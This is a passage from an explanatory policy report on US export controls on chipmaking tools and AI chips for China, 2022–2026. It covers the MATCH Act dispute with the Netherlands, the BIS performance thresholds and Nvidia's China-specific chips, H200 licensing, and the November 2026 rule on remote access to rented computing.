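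Germany has a stake because some of ASML's suppliers are German. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which relays a Politico report, names the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf as exposed. Under the June text, the agencies must consider optics and lasers as possible chokepoint components. If they list German components, Germany would become an allied supplier country with a deadline to meet.

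#### Faster Chinese substitution

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Chinese customers who cannot buy from ASML have a strong reason to help a domestic supplier improve. A ban on servicing could help that supplier directly. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, expects that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the business. Graphein told the Hindustan Times, in *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, that the company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

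Moolenaar replies that China will do this anyway. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+. China has pursued its own lithography machines for years, which supports him. But the objection is that a ban would speed this up, which his reply doesn't address. If a ban brought a good Chinese immersion machine forward from, say, 2035 to 2031, China would lose several years of imports but become independent four years sooner. Whether that would benefit the United States depends largely on how much AI chips matter in the next few years compared with the 2030s. The sponsors tend to think that the near term matters most.

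The softer servicing rule partly weakens the objection. While ASML can keep engineers in Chinese factories, its staff have less reason to leave for a Chinese company, and the factories have less reason to let anyone dismantle their machines.

#### The supply of older chips

Chinese factories also use immersion machines to make most of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The Hindustan Times argues that without new machines the factories could not expand this production, and supply would tighten. The same goes for older kinds of memory, at a time when the industry hopes new Chinese supply will bring down high prices.

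The sponsors worry that machines could be moved from old lines to advanced ones, which would make every sale for 28 nm production unsafe. This only partly answers the objection, because carmakers would still be harmed. How much depends on servicing. A ban on new machines alone would slow the growth of output without cutting existing production, and factories outside China could add capacity over several years. A ban on repairs would also threaten existing production, and much sooner. The agencies therefore have a good reason to approve servicing at ordinary factories, if the final law lets them.

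#### Two sets of penalties

ASML may also be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. In 2026 China adopted decrees against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. Sjoerdsma (2026) explained in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* that the decrees let Beijing take countermeasures and list foreign organisations and individuals who help carry out such laws. A company could face heavy penalties in China for breaking a maintenance contract to comply with American rules, or lose access to American components for honouring it.

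A Dutch law with the same effect would put ASML in a somewhat better position in Europe, because the company would be obeying its own government. The law might not help ASML in China, which could retaliate against the Netherlands instead. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about Chinese countermeasures. He noted that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but would not say whether the government might use them.

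### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, mainly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). On 12 November Moolenaar and two other House committee chairmen called for the final package to include the MATCH Act. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill that month, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported on 18 November. A week later its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the aim was to stop the bill from passing.

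The European governments had hoped that President Trump would stop the MATCH Act. According to Digi24, officials in Brussels complained to the White House and heard that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Pete Ricketts, the lead sponsor in the Senate, told Politico that he would not change the bill to protect European industry.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence package. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, and that the change on servicing was a small win for toolmakers. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the President had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House often seeks changes at this stage.

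On 4 December Sjoerdsma confirmed that the Dutch government still wanted to stop the bill despite the concession, and would look at how to resist its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A right to apply for an American licence does not resolve the Dutch objection, because the US government would still decide whether a Dutch company may repair its own machines.

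The same day, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet had written to Congress, as the lower house of parliament had already done. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that he called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules. American chipmakers also need ASML's machines to make advanced chips. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use this as leverage, but he did not rule it out. He planned to raise the bill with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

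## The extension of controls to AI chips, 2022 and 2023

Before autumn 2022, most Chinese companies could buy finished AI chips from abroad, including Nvidia's best, even though no Chinese factory could buy an EUV machine. Some of the strongest advocates of controls on chipmaking tools wanted those chip sales to continue. BIS decided to restrict both the tools and the chips, so it had to define an AI chip by its performance. It replaced its first definition after a year because Nvidia was selling chips to China that computed as fast as the restricted ones.

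### The case for controlling tools and selling chips

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. According to Abdelhady's *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (2020), the commission recommended controls on chipmaking tools in November 2019, preferably with the Netherlands and Japan. It reasoned that AI depends on advanced chips and the three countries had about 90 percent of the tool industry.

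Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, turned this into a two-part strategy. First, the three governments would refuse to sell China lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nm and below, along with other tools that only they and their allies supply. Second, because China would then have to keep importing its advanced chips, the exporting countries could refuse them to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else. Khan and Flynn estimated that the tool controls would eventually cut Chinese firms' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. Weighted by how advanced the chips are, the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

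The strategy depends on continued chip sales to China. If Chinese companies cannot buy foreign chips, they will buy domestic ones, and their money will help Chinese factories improve. For this reason, Khan and Flynn wanted exports for peaceful commercial use to continue.

They also expected the two kinds of control to affect exporters differently. The world needs roughly the same number of chips wherever they are made. If SMIC cannot build a factory, TSMC or Samsung will eventually build the missing capacity and buy much the same tools, so toolmakers lose little in the long run. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said something similar about the blocked EUV sale, that a machine that could not go to one country would go to another.

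A refused chip sale is harder to replace because the demand comes from the Chinese customer. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, warned that broad controls on chips could severely and irreparably harm the American industry. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state was subsidizing the country's own industry by about $15 billion a year. *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argued that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China.

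For AI chips, Khan proposed that sellers report who bought them and how many. Governments could then cut off buyers who used them for military purposes or developed AI unsafely. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) called for a presumption of denial on EUV and immersion lithography machines, but warned against sweeping controls on general-purpose chips. Like Khan, it recommended that sellers report their sales. Companies selling AI chips above a performance threshold to China would have to do so every quarter and certify that the buyer would not use the chips for human rights abuses. The Commerce Department would update the threshold as chips improved.

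Chip controls have not done Nvidia the irreparable harm that was feared. The company was worth $4.5 trillion in early 2026, after more than three years of controls. This doesn't prove the argument wrong in general, because the AI boom created demand that few people expected in 2021. When customers elsewhere will buy every chip a company can make, a blocked sale to China costs it little, as with Wennink's machines.

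### The case for restricting chips as well

Controls on chipmaking tools act slowly. They stop a factory from expanding or moving to a better process, but the installed machines can keep working for years. Chinese AI developers also do not need domestic factories as long as foreign companies sell them chips. Blocking those sales almost immediately affects a company that wants to train a large model that year.

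Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their AI ambitions. Their statements are evidence that a shortage of chips holds these firms back, but not that chip controls alone caused the shortage, because China can neither buy enough good AI chips nor make enough itself.

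The narrower approach also depends on sellers knowing what a chip is for. NSCAI conceded that end-use controls would not stop a determined adversary, and recommended them mainly to keep American firms from taking part in human rights abuses. BIS thought China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made the problem worse. A chip that a cloud company buys for advertising can run a military simulation the next day, probably without its maker ever finding out.

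By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was also worried that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. If they can, distinguishing civilian from military buyers is of limited use, because a civilian laboratory can train a model that the army later adopts.

Khan and Flynn's warning about import substitution remains the best argument against chip controls, which give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. This matters only if the tool controls can't hold Huawei's suppliers back, so anyone who wants to restrict chips has a reason to want strict tool controls too. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants China cut off from both. In April 2026 it endorsed the MATCH Act for tools and a separate AI OVERWATCH Act for chips, according to its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*.

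Britain's experience with textile machinery suggests that controls on chipmaking tools are better at delaying a rival industry than at preventing one permanently. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution. The technology spread to the United States and continental Europe anyway, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. Lithography machines, however, are far harder to copy than looms.

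#### A treaty that would cover both

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop every country, including the United States, from building AI much smarter than humans. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under inspection. They could keep their chips for permitted uses and transfer them with the approval of a joint technical body. Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement.

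Scher and colleagues also consider having the members dismantle their AI chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others much longer to react. Scher and colleagues prefer to let existing chips keep running safe applications, even though this shortens the warning time. A lasting agreement would have to cover both existing chips, which inspectors can monitor, and chipmaking tools, which determine how quickly a country can make more.

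### October 2022: speed and data transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security went well beyond what Khan or NSCAI had proposed. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send a chip covered by 3A090 to any buyer in China, civilian or military, and BIS would presume denial. A chip was covered if it met two conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more
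- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and AI developers have moved towards them. Multiplying by bit length lets one limit apply to chips that work at different precisions. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which reaches exactly 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers reaches the same figure. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

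The condition on data transfer reflects how developers train large models. A single chip is too small for the job, so they divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. If the links between chips are slow, the processors spend part of their time waiting. A gaming card may compute quickly, but it usually has no fast link to other cards, so the condition also kept most consumer products out of the rule.

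BIS defined the entry by what a chip can do rather than its maker's label, so it covers graphics processors, custom chips and analogue designs. Officials do not have to test chips, because they use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

The 2022 rule also covered Chinese companies that design their own AI chips. These companies have to send their designs abroad for TSMC to make the chips. BIS required a licence for this transfer if the company had used certain software under US jurisdiction to create the design. BIS noted that chips designed by Chinese firms had previously ended up in military use.

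### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the control by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia kept the computing speed and slowed the links, making the A800 from the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, and the H800 from the H100. The figures below are Nvidia's specifications, multiplied out as the 2022 rule requires.

| Chip | Bit length × TOPS | Link speed | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? |
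| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No |

Chinese companies could therefore buy an H800 without a licence but not an A100, even though the H800 computed three times as fast. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, but AI training needs this precision far less than scientific simulations do.

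Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can recover much of the loss. A program can send one batch of results while the processor works on the next, or divide the model so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how it arranged the work to make up for the slower links.

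Nvidia broke no rule by selling these chips. BIS had chosen a condition that chip designers could easily avoid meeting, and had set no separate limit on computing speed.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the condition on data transfer in October 2023, after consulting its technical advisory committees. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculation. It now uses two measures, and the first has much the same scale as before:

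total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which in practice means the 16/14 nm node and below. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

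The cut-offs, which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out and which BIS kept in January 2025, form two tiers.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A chip needs to match only one row. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips a little below the main limit. For many of these chips, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter notifies BIS of a planned shipment and learns whether it may go ahead without a full licence. BIS could therefore see which chips companies were designing near the limit.

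BIS also extended the licence requirement for chips to more countries. It now covered Macau, the countries under a US arms embargo, and many countries that the United States associates with other security or missile risks, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would normally approve sales to the last group, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. The aim was partly to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

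#### Working the formula

Manufacturers usually publish a chip's speed in TFLOPS or TOPS, which already count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The published number therefore equals 2 × MacTOPS, and anyone applying the formula should multiply it by the bit length without doubling it again.

Many brochures also give the speed for "sparse" matrices. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the work if at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, which doubles the advertised speed. BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, where the chip has to process every number. The H100's brochure gives 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity, so the dense figure is 1,979. This corresponds to 989.5 MacTOPS, and the calculation is:

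TPP of the H100 = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Its die is 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or 19.4. The table shows the same calculation for two other chips: the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, and the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card at the time.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed, as published | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
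| H100 | 1,979 TFLOPS | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 TFLOPS | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 TFLOPS | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Below every cut-off |

Doubling the published speed by mistake would wrongly put the H20 in 3A090.b, with a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8. It would not change the result for the H100 or the RTX 4090.

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100 they were based on, so both now needed a licence. The 2022 rule had not covered the RTX 4090 because it lacked a fast interconnect, but the card came under control once BIS dropped interconnect speed as a criterion.

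#### What density adds

With a limit on TPP alone, a company could divide a large chip into several small ones and sell them together. Suppose a designer cut the H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of its area and speed. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But the density of each would still be 19.4, because area and speed shrink together, so 3A090.a would still control all four.

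The density rule does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. If a designer split the H100 into ten chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,583 and need no licence, however dense it was. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips to get the performance of one, which would require more packaging and wiring and lose more time moving data between them. BIS apparently judged these drawbacks enough of a deterrent, or did not want to regulate ordinary small processors.

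The density limits also restrict how fast a permitted data-centre chip can be. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 must keep its density under 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 mm² of silicon. A standard lithography machine can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, so an ordinary single die cannot be large enough. The fastest single-die chip the rule permits therefore has a TPP just under 2,400 and needs a die of about 750 mm² to keep its density below 3.2. The H20 is very close to this limit, with a TPP of 2,368 and a die of 814 mm².

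### Gaming cards and the data-centre exclusion

BIS excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Without this exclusion, the density limits would cover many ordinary gaming cards, which use small, modern and therefore dense dies.

The exclusion can cover one product but not another that uses the same die design. Nvidia uses one design, of about 295 mm², for both the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. By Nvidia's published figures, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7, but Nvidia does not need a licence under this entry to sell it in China, because it is a gaming product.

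The exclusion does not cover the RTX 4090, which Nvidia sells to gamers, because its TPP is above 4,800. Exporters have to notify BIS or apply for a licence. Nvidia responded in December 2023 with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,710.

The exclusion depends on the use the manufacturer intended, but a buyer may use the cards differently. A Chinese company can put gaming cards in a data centre, and a shop selling a single card will not know. Other rules may still apply, for example if the seller knows that the cards are going into a supercomputer. Gaming cards are an awkward substitute for AI chips because they have less memory and slow links, and a company would need a great many of them to train a large model. They are more useful for running small models, so the exclusion weakens the control but does not defeat it.

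### Chips just below the line

Nvidia has designed a chip to fit beneath each version of the rule, and critics argue that any numerical threshold encourages this. They are right that it will keep happening, because designers know exactly what limit to stay under and the Chinese market is large enough to cover the cost of a redesign.

The effect of a threshold depends on how much performance a designer must give up to stay below it. The A800 and H800 lost no computing speed for AI, so the 2022 threshold was a poor one. The RTX 4090 D had 11 percent less TPP than the original card. The H20 had 85 percent less than the H100, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, along with the space and networking to run them.

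Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the same effect across Nvidia's whole range. They compared the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip in 2025, with the fastest chip it could export under each rule. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable chip under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times under the later limits. The gap returns to 3.54 times if China can buy the H200, whose sale the United States has since begun to license. The B300 offered about five times as much computing per dollar as the H20, so the H20's lower price makes up for only part of the difference.

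A fixed limit also becomes stricter as technology advances. The same study found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip becomes about four times as fast in three years, while the best permitted chip gets no faster. NSCAI had wanted the Commerce Department to keep updating its threshold, which would have kept China roughly the same distance behind. BIS left the 4,800 figure unchanged, which fit the Biden administration's aim of having as large a lead as possible.

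The H20 exposed a more serious weakness, which is that TPP measures computing speed but not memory speed. When a language model writes an answer, the chip reads much of the model from memory for each word or part of a word, so memory speed often matters more than computing speed. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it runs existing models well even though it is weak for training. The December 2024 control on HBM did not cover the H20's memory, because it exempts memory already packaged with a processor. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 separately, without waiting for a new formula.

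BIS could replace the threshold with a general ban on chips that are useful for advanced AI. Designers would find it harder to make chips that fall just outside such a ban, but they would not know whether they could sell a chip until officials had reviewed it, and foreign foundries would have even less information to judge by. A numerical limit lets everyone check a product in advance. Its success depends on measuring something that designers cannot reduce without making the chip much less useful for AI, and computing speed is a better measure in this respect than link speed was. A limit that also covered memory bandwidth would have restricted the H20, although Nvidia could then have designed another chip to fit beneath that limit.

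## The H20, the H200 and rented computing power, 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's H20 stayed below every limit in the 2023 rule, but its fast memory made it good at running AI models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it still needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The government reversed course that summer, and by the end of the year President Trump had agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Chinese companies could also rent computing power on even better chips in data centres abroad, and BIS did not clearly restrict such rentals until November 2026.

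### The H20 and a share of the revenue

BIS restricted the H20 by notifying Nvidia directly instead of changing the control list. Nvidia needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. This requirement covered memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, but it bound only the companies that BIS had informed.

Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* also describes this arrangement.

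The payment did not make the H20 less useful to the Chinese military, so it is hard to justify on security grounds. It also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been preparing stricter controls and thought the president agreed. US officials said the policy changed suddenly after Huang called Trump.

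The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package.

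| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The limits are just above the MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200. They exclude the B200, which belongs to Nvidia's next generation, called Blackwell.

#### The volume cap

BIS also limited how much of each product a company can send to China:

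TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The cap compares exports of a chip with US deliveries of the same chip, counted from its launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could export at most 500,000. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore an allowance of zero. The cap still permits large exports of a popular chip that has been on sale for years.

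The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to pass on the weights (the learned numbers) of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

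#### Testing and the tariff

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export, and the testing must take place there. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from any other country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first.

The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive in the United States, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. The Constitution bans taxes on exports but not tariffs on imports, which may be one reason the chips are routed through the country. If the customs value equalled the sale price, $1 billion of sales would bring in $250 million.

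Chinese buyers could comment on the licence conditions. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for edits. Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes. The department said it has long consulted applicants in this way, which is plausible, but here the comments came from the companies the conditions were supposed to restrain.

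### What Nvidia sold and why it stopped

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes the figures from licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. None of the chips had shipped by May.

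Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing held up most imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The Standard cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

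Nvidia had probably not recorded most of the stored chips as sales that quarter. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecasts included none. She gave no reason, but one likely reason is that Nvidia had little business left to lose there. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, as saying that China had already largely refused deliveries.

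The halt also came amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

### Renting instead of buying

A company can train a model on AI chips it does not own by renting time on them in someone else's data centre. It sends its data and program over the internet and downloads the trained model. A Chinese company could do this with chips in Malaysia that it could not legally have imported.

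The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included chips that such a company only rented. BIS had long advised that a cloud provider exports nothing when it lets a customer use its computers, since no goods, software or technology reach the customer. National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. The imports are only indirect evidence that Chinese companies rented chips there, because American cloud companies also build data centres in the region and smugglers may have moved some chips on to China.

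The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to control where computing power went. The rule required licences for AI chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced models. A customer could still receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration did not introduce a replacement control on rented computing for another eighteen months.

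### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence to ship AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

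Dividing the limit by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review does the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

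This limit is low for training a large model. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The limit is also less than half the Diffusion Rule's licence-free amount, although the two are not quite comparable. The Diffusion Rule's amount applied to the chips a customer received in a year, whereas the new limit applies to the computing power that Chinese and other restricted companies can use at one time.

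#### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay below the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. BIS therefore counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only over a network.

A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and use them for five separate jobs, such as answering users' questions in five countries. But to train one large model on all 3,500 chips, it would have to connect the sites, and the limit would then apply to the total. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than it restricts running finished models.

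The following cases assume that the data centre is in Japan unless the table says otherwise, and that it has covered chips.

| What the data centre provides | Licence needed under the new data-centre control? |
| --- | --- |
| 700 H100s to one Chinese company | No (11.1 million TPP) |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites to one Chinese company | Yes (12.7 million TPP) |
| 400 H100s to each of two Chinese companies at one site | Yes (12.7 million TPP) |
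| 2,000 H100s to a Singapore company that trains a model for a Chinese one | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, only for recommending videos | No, if the exporter reports it to BIS |
| 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, in Texas | No |

The last row shows a surprising gap in the controls. Export controls do not apply to chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported.

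The exception for recommending videos covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security, and the exception lets companies such as online shops and social networks keep their services running. It applies only if the system does nothing else and generates no new content. However, the same chips could train a language model overnight, and BIS would learn of it only from the data centre or someone who checks on it.

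#### Who has to check

BIS now expects a data centre's supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

The data centre also has duties, even if it bought its chips years ago. When it begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, as it does when a Chinese factory moves a tool to an advanced production line. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

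#### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS also began requiring a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, though exports there already needed a licence under the 2023 rule.

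The November rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It also tightens the checks that foundries must make on Chinese-designed chips.

#### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered some rented computing. Under this interpretation, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's total computing power. The test has no minimum size, so it could apply to a data centre well below the 12 million limit. BIS asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims contestable, and a company that followed the earlier advice on cloud computing would have a reasonable defence.

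It is also unclear whether the law lets BIS regulate renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS partly avoids the problem by regulating the chips and how their owners use them. The legal argument for this approach is strongest for new shipments and weaker for chips that a foreign company has owned for years and never moved.

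The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that BIS issued. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Presidents and agencies changed export policy toward China several times in these two years without a vote in Congress. Two bills would limit their freedom to do so. The original version of the AI Overwatch Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain AI chip exports, so that Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. This would have been a weak check, since the president can veto a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by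 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

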